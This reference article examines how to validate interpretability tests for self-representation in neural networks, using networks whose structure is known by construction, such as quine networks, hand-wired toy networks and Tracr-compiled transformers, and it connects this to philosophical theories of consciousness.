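# Validating tests of self-representation on neural networks whose structure is known by construction

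## What the tests claim to detect and why known networks are needed

A neural network computes by passing numbers, called activations, through layers of simple units. The activations at a given moment make up the network's internal state. Most research on these states is about how they relate to the input, such as whether a unit in an image classifier responds to faces. Less of it is about whether any of the state concerns the network itself. Self-representation means that a state has content about itself or about the whole it is part of.

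Three kinds of test bear on whether a neural network represents itself. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read a quantity off the network's activations, intervene on the activations and observe the output, or compute how much information one part of the network carries about another. They apply all three to trained networks whose inner workings nobody fully knows, so it is hard to say how often the results are wrong. One way to find out is to run the tests on networks whose builders decided the structure in advance. The builders then have ground truth, which is knowledge of a network's internal structure that does not depend on the test being examined.

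### Self-representation and the same-order theory

The notion of self-representation comes from the philosophy of consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's general entry on consciousness traces it back at least to Franz Brentano, who held in 1874 that a conscious state is about both an object outside itself, such as a tree, and itself. The main rival view is the higher-order theory, on which a state becomes conscious when a second, separate state represents it. On that account, someone consciously sees a tree because she also has a thought, usually an unconscious one, that she is seeing a tree. The same-order theory instead holds that a conscious state represents itself.

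Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, lists eleven versions of the same-order monitoring view and finds fault with most of them. In the strongest version, the monitoring state and the monitored state are identical. This conflicts with naturalistic accounts of representation, which require a causal link between a representation and its object, because a state cannot cause itself. Treating the awareness as a logical part of the state, as believing the weather is nice is part of being glad about it, runs into the same problem, since a state cannot cause its own logical parts either. Kriegel then splits the conscious state into two parts, one of which represents the other. This allows causation between the parts, but the view starts to look like a reworded higher-order theory, since both need a monitor and something for it to monitor, and they differ only over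 which of these to call the conscious state.

Kriegel's solution is that the two parts of a conscious state should be integrated by an actual cognitive process, not just counted as one by a theorist. They should be joined like the atoms of a molecule, which all survive if they are scattered, although the molecule does not. Kriegel applies this to an imaginary patient with blindsight, borrowed from the philosopher Charles Siewert. She can make correct judgements about objects that she has no experience of seeing, and she also makes judgements about those judgements. She may therefore have a perceptual state and a second state about it, but still no conscious perception. Kriegel's explanation is that the two states are not integrated.

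An integrated whole should have causal powers that its parts would lack if they merely sat side by side, and Kriegel concludes that this difference is empirically testable. Someone building networks can set up the comparison by putting the same two parts into two networks and integrating them in only one.

Robert Van Gulick holds a related view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, he proposes that a perceptual state the brain broadcasts widely acquires content about itself when the brain incorporates it into its model of the self. The entry leaves it unclear whether the conscious perception is the resulting global state or only a component of it. It also finds that neither philosopher has fully explained why integration should give rise to experience. That gap matters less for testing, because a test for self-representation can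 detect a structure without settling whether it gives rise to experience.

### Things that look like self-representation

Feedback is easy to mistake for self-representation. If a unit has a connection back to itself with weight 0.9, its value at each step is nine tenths of its previous value plus any new input. The unit's past now affects its present, but that doesn't mean its value represents the unit itself. The value is only a fading total of the unit's inputs. *Theories of Consciousness as Reflexivity* argues, however, that recursive processing explains reflexive awareness better than any self-representing data structure does. If that is right, the tests should detect some form of feedback, and they would need different controls.

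Parts of a network also carry information about other parts automatically, because each layer's activations are a function of the layer before. Some models are designed to do more. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (Ding, Wei and Xu, 2023) describes pairs of networks in which the second reads the hidden units of the first and predicts how confident the first one is. The second network contains a monitor variable, which is an internal variable built to record the value of another, called its target variable. This is much more than a correlation, but it fits the higher-order theory, in which one state is about another, separate state. A same-order theorist would want the two states to be integrated.

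Any test based on information also has to get round a triviality. The standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another is mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the uncertainty about X minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows Y. Put X in place of Y and nothing remains, so I(X;X) = H(X), the largest value possible. Every state of every system carries full information about itself, and this holds for the position of a light switch as much as for a brain.

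A state that only carries information about itself can never be wrong about itself, whereas representation in the stronger sense allows error. Kriegel's theory allows such errors, and critics have objected that nothing in it seems to stop a perception of green from combining with the judgement "I am experiencing yellow". This may be a philosophical defect, but it is useful for experiments because if a monitor variable can be wrong about its target, an experimenter can set it wrong on purpose.

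### Three families of test

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the notions of representation current in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels, without ranking them: a state may carry information, hold it in a form that the system could use, or play an actual causal role. The three families of test correspond fairly well to these levels. Much of the trouble with the tests comes from running a test at one level and reporting the result as a finding about another.

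Information measures belong to the least demanding level. Positive mutual information between a monitor variable and its target shows little more than that the two vary together. Baker and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a person's heart rate represents her excitement. More elaborate measures quantify how much the parts of a network constrain one another beyond what each part does alone. Since Kriegel's theory depends on integration, these measures are natural candidates for testing it. A high score would show that the parts are integrated, but not whether any of them is about another.

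With a probe, the experimenter runs many inputs through the network, records the activations at some layer, labels each record with the quantity of interest, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The experimenter then scores the classifier on inputs it did not see in training. A good score supports the claim that the layer contains the quantity in a form that simple computation later in the network could read. The classifier has to be simple because a powerful enough one would succeed at almost any layer. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain the identity of the object in view, but not in a form that a linear decoder can extract.

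A probe can show that a network encodes a quantity, but not that the network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this limitation as part of a broader problem, the mismatch between the quantity a method measures and the claim a researcher makes. Probes for self-representation can also mislead because a probe that reads a unit's value from a layer containing that unit always succeeds.

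Interventions test use. The central one is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on another input. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, set it out in a form that a reader can check by hand. The experimenter starts with a causal model H, a guess at the algorithm that the network N follows, and pairs each variable in H with some of the network's activations. The experimenter then picks two inputs, a base b and a source s, runs the network on s, and records the activations paired with one variable. Next the network runs on b with those activations forced to their recorded values, while everything downstream computes as usual. The same swap in H yields a prediction. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which network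 and model agree:

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[ N(b ← s) = H(b ← s) ]

Here N(b ← s) and H(b ← s) are the outputs on the base after the swap. The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 when they differ, following the notation of *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026). The sum runs over the n pairs of inputs.

Geiger and colleagues use the example of a network that computes logical AND. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, rotates them by 20 degrees to get two hidden values h₁ and h₂, and outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Its output is always correct. Suppose we guess that h₁ holds the first input and h₂ the second. To test this, we run the base input (0, 1) but replace the first variable with its value from the source input (1, 1). The causal model now has two true inputs and outputs "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, which is below 1.8,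 so the network outputs "false".

That is the only disagreement among the sixteen pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 0.94. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered "false" would agree with the model on twelve of the pairs and score 0.75. The guess was also nearly right. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the agreement perfect, because the two inputs were represented along directions that mixed the two units. Geiger and colleagues call the earlier negative conclusion spurious, and they can show exactly where it came from because they wrote the weights themselves.

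A high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on the pairs that the experimenter tried, according to *PLOT* (2026), but does not establish that the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that IIA also uses only the causal model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and graph. Geiger and colleagues found a related problem with a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. They reached an IIA of 100 per cent for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer analysis, the activations held the identities of the two words, and no separate record of the relation between them. A variable that seems to be about a network's own state could similarly turn out to be several separate facts about the input.

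### Error rates

Two numbers describe how well a test works. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a property that the test detects, and the false positive rate is the share of cases without the property that the test wrongly flags. Measuring sensitivity requires cases known to have the property, called positive controls, while measuring the false positive rate requires cases known to lack it, called negative controls.

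In 2009, researchers ran a famous negative control for brain imaging by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time, which did not correct for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that predicted the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks, in which probing and even causal methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

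False positives do the most damage when the property is rare. Suppose a test for self-representation has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3, and that 5 per cent of the networks under study have the property. Out of 1,000 networks, 50 have it, and the test flags 45 of those. The other 950 lack it, and the test flags 285 of those as well. The probability that a flagged network has the property is therefore

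(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.330 ≈ 0.14.

Perfect sensitivity would raise the probability that a flagged network has the property to only 0.15, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.047 would raise it to one half. A negative result is much more informative, since only 5 of the 670 unflagged networks have the property.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, because nobody knows the true share. Someone who assumes that half of all large networks represent themselves would calculate a probability of 0.75 from the same flag. Whatever share they assume, people need the test's error rates to calculate this probability. Nobody can count the errors on trained networks, because nobody knows which flags are false.

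### The proposal

The proposal is to build some networks with reflexive structure and some without, run the tests on them, and count how often the tests are wrong. A network has reflexive structure if its wiring lets it act on its own state or a record of that state.

Two small networks illustrate the controls. In the positive control, a hidden unit T drives the network's answer, a second unit M copies T, and the network reads M to report on T. In the negative control, M still copies T, but nothing reads M, and the network computes the report directly from the input along a separate path. If both paths compute the same function, the two networks behave identically. The mutual information between M and T is also the same in both, and a probe on M recovers T equally well. Overwriting M, however, changes the report only in the positive control. An experimenter who relied on probes or mutual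 information would therefore flag both networks, and only an intervention on the right unit would distinguish them. Other negative controls could have feedback but no monitor, or random weights.

The experimenter knows how the network is wired because they built it, but whether this kind of wiring amounts to self-representation is open to dispute, especially in a network of a few units. The experimenter can directly measure how well a test detects reflexive structure, but needs a separate argument to show that the test detects self-representation.

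Estimating a test's false positive rate also takes many negative controls. A test that raises no false alarms on 20 controls could still have a false positive rate of up to 0.14, at 95 per cent confidence. In the example, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right when the rate is 0.047. Bringing the upper limit below that figure takes a little over 60 controls with no false alarms, and the controls must differ enough to count as separate trials.

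The proposal would join two literatures. Philosophers and modellers of consciousness have described what a self-representing system would need, but they have paid less attention to how often a test for self-representation would err. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, have worried about error for some time. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) proposed checking probes and causal methods on transformers compiled from written programs. Such checks have mostly targeted ordinary computations, such as sorting or counting.

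No published study appears to have run the whole procedure for self-representation. The closest is probably *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), in which a learner predicts the functional consequences of interventions on itself. The learner never sees labels such as "critical" or "redundant" for its parts. In the synthetic benchmark, the experimenters know the structure by construction and use that knowledge only to grade what the learner has found out about itself. The proposal would use it to grade the tests instead.

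## Quine networks and networks of a few neurons

An obvious candidate for a positive control is a network that outputs a complete description of itself. Such networks exist, and they imitate a kind of computer program called a quine, which prints its own source code. Here is one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The program's first line stores a template. The second line prints the template with a copy of the template inserted at the marker %r, and the output is the same two lines. The program never opens its own file. One part of the program is data that the other part acts on, and the data contain enough information to rebuild both parts.

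### A network that outputs its own weights

A neural network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, are the nearest thing it has to source code. In *Neural Network Quine*, Chang and Lipson (2018) trained a network to output its own weights. It cannot output them all at once, because a last layer that turns A values into B outputs has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is greater than 1. Instead, the network takes the position of one weight as input and outputs that weight's value, so a full self-description takes 20,100 runs.

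The network receives the position as a list of 20,100 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at that position. If it received the position as an ordinary number, it would have to give similar answers for positions 500 and 501, where the weights may be very different. But the long list creates the counting problem at the input instead of the output, because connecting 20,100 inputs to 100 hidden units takes about two million more weights. Chang and Lipson set these weights randomly, kept them fixed, and required the network to describe only the weights that training can change.

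Training minimises the total squared error over all positions c,

L = Σ ( f(c) − w_c )²

where f(c) is the network's output for position c and w_c is the weight actually there. Every adjustment that improves the predictions also changes the values to be predicted, so Chang and Lipson held the targets still for one pass through the positions and then updated them. The loss started at 90.16, and the best standard optimiser brought it down to 32.10, a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.040 per weight. They did much better with a method they call regeneration, which overwrites the weights with the network's own predictions. Alternating this with ordinary training cut the loss to 0.86, or about 0.0065 per weight.

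They also trained a version to classify handwritten digits at the same time. It reached 90.41 per cent accuracy, against 96.33 per cent for an identical network that only classified digits. Its self-description got worse after the first few passes, because the optimiser was minimising both errors together and reduced the error on the digits by making the self-description less accurate.

### The all-zero network

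Chang and Lipson expected only a network whose weights are all zero to reach a loss of exactly zero. Their 20,100 weights consist of two blocks of 100 × 100 and 100 connections to the output, which leaves no room for biases, the constants that units often add to their inputs. When every weight is zero, each unit after the fixed input connections sums zeros and outputs zero. The network therefore outputs 0 for every position, which is correct because every weight is 0.

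Chang and Lipson call this the zero quine. Regeneration without any training in between converged on it rapidly. They judged their best solution to be non-trivial because its weights were of ordinary size. They were right to check, because a test based on self-reproduction alone would rank the zero quine above every network they trained. A simple fix is to divide the loss by the sum of the squared weights. A network that outputs 0 everywhere then scores 1, however small its weights, and the zero quine's score is undefined (0/0).

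Intervening on the weights reveals more. Suppose an experimenter changes one weight in the zero quine to 0.3. A signal has to pass through three sets of weights to reach the output, and two of them still block it, so the network keeps outputting 0 for that weight. The trained quine would probably do little better. Training made its description accurate, but no connection carries a weight's new value to the output, so if a weight changes from 0.1 to 0.3, the network should still output something near 0.1.

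Later self-replicating networks have a different weakness. In *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022), the network receives a weight's current value and position, and has to return the value. It counts as a self-replicator if it returns all its weights to within a small margin. Training usually produces non-trivial solutions with errors below one part in ten million. This doesn't by itself show an improvement on Chang and Lipson's result, because a network that simply passed its first input, the weight's current value, through to its output would meet the standard perfectly. Such a network would do equally well on any other network's weights, so an experimenter can detect it by testing it on those.

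*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021) argues that quine networks are hardly self-replicating, because they depend on outside machinery for training and copying. A similar objection applies to calling them self-representing. An outside program queries the network for each weight in turn and collects the outputs, and the network would compute the same things if the program discarded them. Because the quine outputs its own weights but never uses that output, it lacks the reflexive structure that a positive control needs.

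### What the recursion theorem guarantees

Chang and Lipson's best network describes itself only approximately, but an exact and non-trivial version must exist. A machine can print its own full description without storing all of it in advance. *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) gives the standard construction, which uses a machine with two parts, Alice and Bob. Alice prints a description of Bob. Bob takes whatever text it is given, computes the description of a machine that would print that text, and writes that description in front of the text. Since the text is Bob's description, the machine that would print it is Alice. The output is therefore Alice's description followed by Bob's, which describes the whole machine. This avoids an infinite regress because Alice contains a description of Bob, but Bob computes the description of Alice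 rather than storing it.

The general result is Kleene's recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses the theorem to derive a program that outputs its own description.

The result carries over to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2018) points out that recurrent networks with rational weights can compute whatever a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can. *Modeling the Mind* (2015) gives an estimate of 886 neurons for a network with this power. Let g(e) be the description of a recurrent network that runs program e, and let f(e) be the program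 that prints g(e) and stops. By the theorem, some program e behaves like f(e), so e prints g(e). The network that g(e) describes runs e, and therefore outputs g(e), its own description.

A quine network's output describes its wiring and weights, which are fixed before the network starts running, but leaves out its activations at any given moment. The output is about the whole network in one sense, but by "the whole" a same-order theorist means a conscious state, which is a passing pattern of activity.

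A complete record of the current state is also much harder to obtain than a complete record of the design. Svozil proves a limit on self-inspection for systems in which every measurement disturbs what it measures. Counting states gives another limit. A network of 100 on-off units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but if ten of the units record the rest, their record can take only 2¹⁰ values, so a monitor has to be selective about what it records.

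Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the recursion theorem to obtain a program that simulates its own running for a limited number of steps. They distinguish this from a quine, which describes only its own structure. They stress that the existence of such a program does not show that any actual language model introspects.

### The small network argument

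Two neurons that excite each other are enough to form a network that acts on its own current state. This is awkward for theories of consciousness that rest on such wiring, and Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) extended the objection to other theories in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They described a tiny network for each of the brain processes that researchers had proposed as explanations of consciousness. Two connected neurons provide recurrent processing, and three can fire in synchrony. Seven neurons (three inputs, three competitors and a controller) can compete and settle into a stable, resonant state. A thermostat, which links perception to action, needs only a sensor neuron and an output neuron. Since hardly anyone would call these networks conscious, the proposed processes cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

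Requiring more neurons doesn't help much. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason why the line should be more capable of consciousness than three neurons. Requiring complexity doesn't help much either. They describe nine neurons in three loosely connected clusters. Each neuron has many possible activity levels, each written as a string of binary digits. The neurons in a cluster agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. The total never exceeds 200 milliseconds, so a cluster can agree on any number of digits within that time, and a leading measure of neural complexity gives the network a high score.

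*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies the argument to higher-order theory. If a higher-order thought is just the second stage of a two-stage computation, the theory implies that every two-stage computer program is conscious. If it is a thought in the everyday human sense, small networks no longer count as conscious, but the theory's proponents must then explain which other systems have thoughts.

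Henry Shevlin's undated draft *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* argues that if a theory holds that some mechanism is sufficient for consciousness, and an engineer can build a simple system that has the mechanism but is not conscious, then the theory is false. Shevlin imagines a video camera connected to a unit that models its surroundings. A second unit monitors the first and stores records that the system is in a certain visual state. A defender of higher-order theory can reply that these records are not thoughts and the camera's states are not sensations. Shevlin accepts that this reply is natural, but it changes the question from what makes a state conscious to what makes something a thought, and an engineer might be able to build a simple system that meets the criteria for thought as well.

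The same argument can arise about the earlier positive control, in which the network reads unit M, a copy of unit T, to report on T. M is a single-number version of Shevlin's monitoring unit. No one disputes how M is wired, but someone can still deny that it represents anything.

### Three replies

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, argues that any principled theory must have some simplest system that satisfies it, and that adding a minimum size merely to avoid an uncomfortable result is unscientific. Albantakis defends integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure and counts some very small systems as conscious. Doerig and colleagues reply that data cannot determine where the boundary between conscious and non-conscious systems lies. Researchers test theories of consciousness on people who see a stimulus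 on some trials and miss it on others, and a small network allows no such comparison. Albantakis agrees that nobody can check a toy network directly. On her view, a theory must be supported by evidence from healthy adults who can report their experiences, and researchers can then use it to infer which small systems are conscious.

Shevlin thinks that accepting the minimal case also has a moral drawback, because many people would feel obliged to give a conscious robot some moral status. This drawback is much smaller for self-representation, because someone can say that M represents T in a five-unit network without thinking that anyone should worry about the network's welfare. A same-order theorist can't say this as easily, because on that theory the right kind of self-representation makes a state conscious. The theorist has to either explain why M's representation of T is not the right kind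 or accept that the network has a conscious state.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, discuss the global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when a central workspace broadcasts it to the rest of the system. They describe a five-neuron network that comes close to meeting their conditions for consciousness, with two sensory neurons, one that controls entry to the workspace, one that processes what enters, and one that moves a limb. They take the objection that such a small network isn't conscious to suggest that consciousness requires something more, perhaps the capacity to represent, to think or to act as an agent, or a self-model that separates changes the system caused from changes it didn't. For any such condition, they would ask whether the science of consciousness gives a reason for it and whether the system in question meets it.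 They doubt that a tiny network could think or be an agent.

Doerig and colleagues warn that an ingredient added to rescue a mechanism may explain more than the mechanism does. Self-representation raises a worse problem. If the missing ingredient is the capacity to represent, an experimenter cannot decide whether M represents T without first saying what that capacity consists of, which was the original question.

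Herzog and colleagues treat recurrence, attention and complexity as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Shevlin considers a related retreat, in which a theory is meant only to identify which states are conscious in humans. The simple robot then doesn't refute the theory, but the theory must be incomplete, since people have something the robot lacks. A theory that gives only necessary conditions can still supply negative controls, because a network without a necessary feature lacks the property, but it cannot supply positive controls.

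### From wiring to label

The builder of a small network can tell whether a record in it matches its target, whether the record changes when the target does, and whether the network acts on the record. The networks discussed so far differ on these points.

| Network | Record matches its target | Record follows changes in the target | Network acts on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero quine | Yes | No | No |
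| Trained quine | Nearly | No | No |
| Copier given its own weights | Yes | Only if someone supplies the new values | No |
| M copies T, but nothing reads M | Yes | Yes | No |
| M copies T, and the report depends on M | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers know every entry in the table from how the networks were built, but they need a theory of representation to decide which columns a record must satisfy to count as a representation. Their choice of theory changes the error rates they measure.

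Suppose an experimenter builds 100 networks. In 40 of them the report depends on M, in another 40 nothing reads M, and the last 20 have no monitor. A probe looks for a copy of T and flags all 80 networks that have one. If a record only has to follow its target, the probe has made no mistakes. If the network also has to act on the record, 60 networks lack the property and the probe has wrongly flagged 40 of them, a false positive rate of 0.67. Someone who thinks no network this small can represent anything would put the rate at 0.80 for the same networks and probe results.

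Researchers can still share the networks if they publish the wiring and let others apply their own labels. They will agree most easily about the 20 networks with no monitor, which lack the property on all three views. Disagreement over positive controls is harder to resolve, because on the third view the collection contains none. Researchers who hold that view can use the collection to measure the probe's false positive rate but not its sensitivity.

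## Transformers compiled from programs

Measuring a test's false positive rate takes dozens of networks, which would be slow to wire by hand. Lindner and colleagues built a compiler, Tracr, that can produce them instead. It takes a short program and computes, without training, the weights of a transformer that runs it. Transformers are the networks behind current language models.

A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Together these lists form the residual stream. Attention layers copy information from one position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) compute new values from the numbers at a single position. Both kinds of layer read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

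### The RASP language

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP so that each instruction matches something a transformer can do. Its basic object is the sequence operation, or s-op, which turns the input into another sequence of the same length. Given "hello", the s-op `tokens` returns the five letters and `indices` returns 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. A program can also change each element of an s-op separately, as an MLP does in a transformer. For example, `3 * indices` returns 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

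A program needs a selector and an aggregate instruction to move information between positions. The selector compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The aggregate instruction then gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selected. Suppose the input is "hey", each position selects all the earlier ones, and the values are 1, 2 and 3. The first position has nothing before it, so it gets the default value of 0. The second gets 1, and the third gets 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. In a transformer, this select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer.

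Weiss and colleagues worked out how many layers and heads each program would need, but did not compute the weights. They trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and on seven of them the best transformer exceeded 99.5 per cent accuracy. But a trained transformer doesn't necessarily follow the program written for its task, so to know that a network runs a given program, someone has to build the program into it. The program for sorting needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer averaged 99.0 per cent accuracy on it, against 99.8 for those with two. The one-layer transformers seemed to be counting how often each token occurred, which the program doesn't do.

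### From program to weights

Lindner and colleagues' main example is a program called `frac_prevs`, which computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns it into a transformer in six steps.

1. It draws a graph of which operations depend on which. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
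2. It lists the values that each operation could produce. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the length of the input are. With at most four letters, `frac_prevs` can take only seven values, from 0 to 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP, and the select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these pieces to layers, so that each comes after the pieces it depends on.
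5. It gives every s-op its own part of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that part for the s-op throughout the network.
6. It converts the result into ordinary weight matrices.

The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. Six of those record which token is at a position (a, b, c, x, a beginning-of-sequence marker, or padding), five record the position, and one is always 1. The remaining two of the 14 hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

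If the input is the letters x, a, c, x, the first attention layer does nothing and is there only because the architecture has to start with one. The first MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at both x's. The second attention layer averages the `is_x` values over the positions so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into the `frac_prevs` dimension. The last MLP does nothing. Real attention gives every position some weight, but Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so the weight on an unselected position is too small to matter.

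The builder therefore knows where every variable is before running any test, and can use that knowledge to recognize a misleading probe result. The input dimension for "x" holds a 1 exactly where `is_x` will later hold one, so a probe trained to read `is_x` would succeed on the residual stream before the first MLP has computed `is_x`. That success would not show that the network had already computed the variable.

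### Five networks with the same target variable

The following test suite of five networks is an illustration made for this reference. Nobody has published results on it, but it is small enough to work out by hand. The input is two letters, each x or y. In every network, the target variable d is 1 if the letters match and 0 if they don't. The networks differ in how they compute and use a later variable, m.

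```
# shared by all five networks
prev = the letter one place earlier
d    = (tokens == prev)

# 1. unrelated: m has nothing to do with d
m = copy(prev == "x");     answer = d

# 2. recomputing: m works out d's value again from the letters
m = copy(tokens == prev);  answer = d

# 3. answering: m carries d to the ordinary answer
m = copy(d);               answer = m

# 4. feedback: the network emits d and reads it back
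answer = d;                m = the answer, as input to the next pass

# 5. reporting: m records d for a later report
m = copy(d);               answer = d;     report = m
```

Here `copy` is a select-aggregate step in which each position selects only itself. It is included because Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations into one. If the builder wrote m = d instead, Tracr might compute m directly from the letters, which would turn the reporting network into a recomputing network without anyone noticing. A Tracr program also has a single output, so the reporting network has to return its answer and its report as a pair. In the unrelated and recomputing networks, the last step should take m as an input and ignore it, because Tracr might drop a variable that no later step takes as input.

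In the suite, only the reporting network serves as a positive control, because it alone uses m to report to someone about d. The other four networks are negative controls.

The first test uses a probe trained to predict d from m. Its only input must be m, because every network in the suite has d somewhere in its residual stream. For the inputs xx, xy, yx and yy, d is 1, 0, 0 and 1. In the unrelated network, m is 1, 1, 0 and 0, so no classifier can do better than chance. In the other four networks, m always equals d, so the probe is always right. The test therefore flags three of the four negative controls.

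The second test is an interchange intervention on d. The experimenter runs a network on xx, where d is 1, but replaces d with its value on xy, which is 0. In the unrelated and recomputing networks, m stays at 1 because neither computes m from d. In the answering and reporting networks, m drops to 0. In the feedback network, the answer changes to 0, and m is 0 when that answer comes back as input. The test therefore flags two of the four negative controls.

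| Network | Control | Probe reads d from m | Changing d changes m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unrelated | Negative | No | No |
| 2. Recomputing | Negative | Yes | No |
| 3. Answering | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Feedback | Negative | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Reporting | Positive | Yes | Yes |

The result for the feedback network depends on which answer the experimenter feeds back after intervening on d, a detail that is easy to overlook. If the network receives its original answer instead of the new one, m doesn't change, and the intervention flags only one negative control in four. Adding noise to the variables would also turn each yes-or-no result into a matter of degree.

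Trained networks can also contain variables that a probe can read but that the output hardly depends on. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the network has to predict which bracket closes next. Probes recovered how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that these probes had found did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking attention to a random position. However, further interventions suggested that the attention layer did use the probe directions to compute where to attend.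 The removal result therefore shows that the network could do without these directions, but it may still have used them.

### Why these are not general error rates

The probe wrongly flagged three of the four negative controls and the intervention two of the four, but these rates depend on which networks are in the suite. With ten more variants of the recomputing network, the probe would wrongly flag 13 of 14 negative controls and the intervention only 2 of 14. With ten more variants of the unrelated network instead, the probe would wrongly flag 3 of 14. A confidence interval wouldn't help, because the negative controls are not a random sample from any population.

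As with the smaller networks, the counts also depend on which networks the experimenter labels positive. If reflexive structure is enough, the answering and feedback networks also qualify, which leaves two negative controls. The probe wrongly flags one of them, and the intervention flags neither. On this suite, the intervention always correctly detects whether m depends on d, and it makes mistakes only when someone treats that dependence as evidence of a report.

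A larger and less hand-picked collection is feasible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) lists existing sets of 121 and 86 RASP programs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs and compiled them all. In a sample of 10,000, about 60 per cent gave the same outputs on 1,000 test inputs as at least one other program, although only about 5 per cent had identical code. Such a collection should therefore contain many networks that behave alike but differ internally, and a test for self-representation has to handle such networks. An experimenter could search the code for variables that record other variables, label the networks accordingly, and measure the test's error rates on programs from this generator. Those rates would still be weak evidence about language models, because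 the programs were generated at random rather than designed to do anything.

Thurnherr and Riesen used their collection to train a decompiler, a network that takes a compiled transformer's weights as input and outputs a program. On new examples, 73 per cent of its programs computed the same function as the original, but only 26 per cent matched the original code exactly. Exact matching is more relevant to self-representation, although it is probably too strict, since differently written programs can describe the same wiring. The recomputing and answering networks always give the same answer, so a decompiler could output one network's program when given the other's weights and still be scored as functionally correct.

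The result of an intervention test depends on which interventions the experimenter allows, even when the set of networks is fixed. In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) compiled two programs for one rule, which is true at a position if the token there is b and the previous one is a. The programs agree on all 30 sequences of a's and b's up to four letters long, but one breaks the rule into more steps. Lžičař removed a known intermediate variable, recorded how the output changed, and checked which pair of directions in the residual stream best predicted the change on held-out sequences.

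The pair the compiler had assigned to the variable predicted the change almost perfectly. Pairs assigned to other variables predicted it badly, with relative errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had errors between 0.009 and 0.058, so a pair the compiler never assigned can look nearly right. At the final output step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. The test also stopped working for three of the four intermediate variables when Lžičař let each pair's two directions mix freely instead of varying separately. An error rate measured with one kind of intervention at one point in the network may therefore not hold for another intervention or another point.

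### Telling a report from an answer

Neither test can distinguish the answering network from the reporting network, because in both networks m is an exact copy of d and changes when d does. The networks differ only in what happens to m afterwards.

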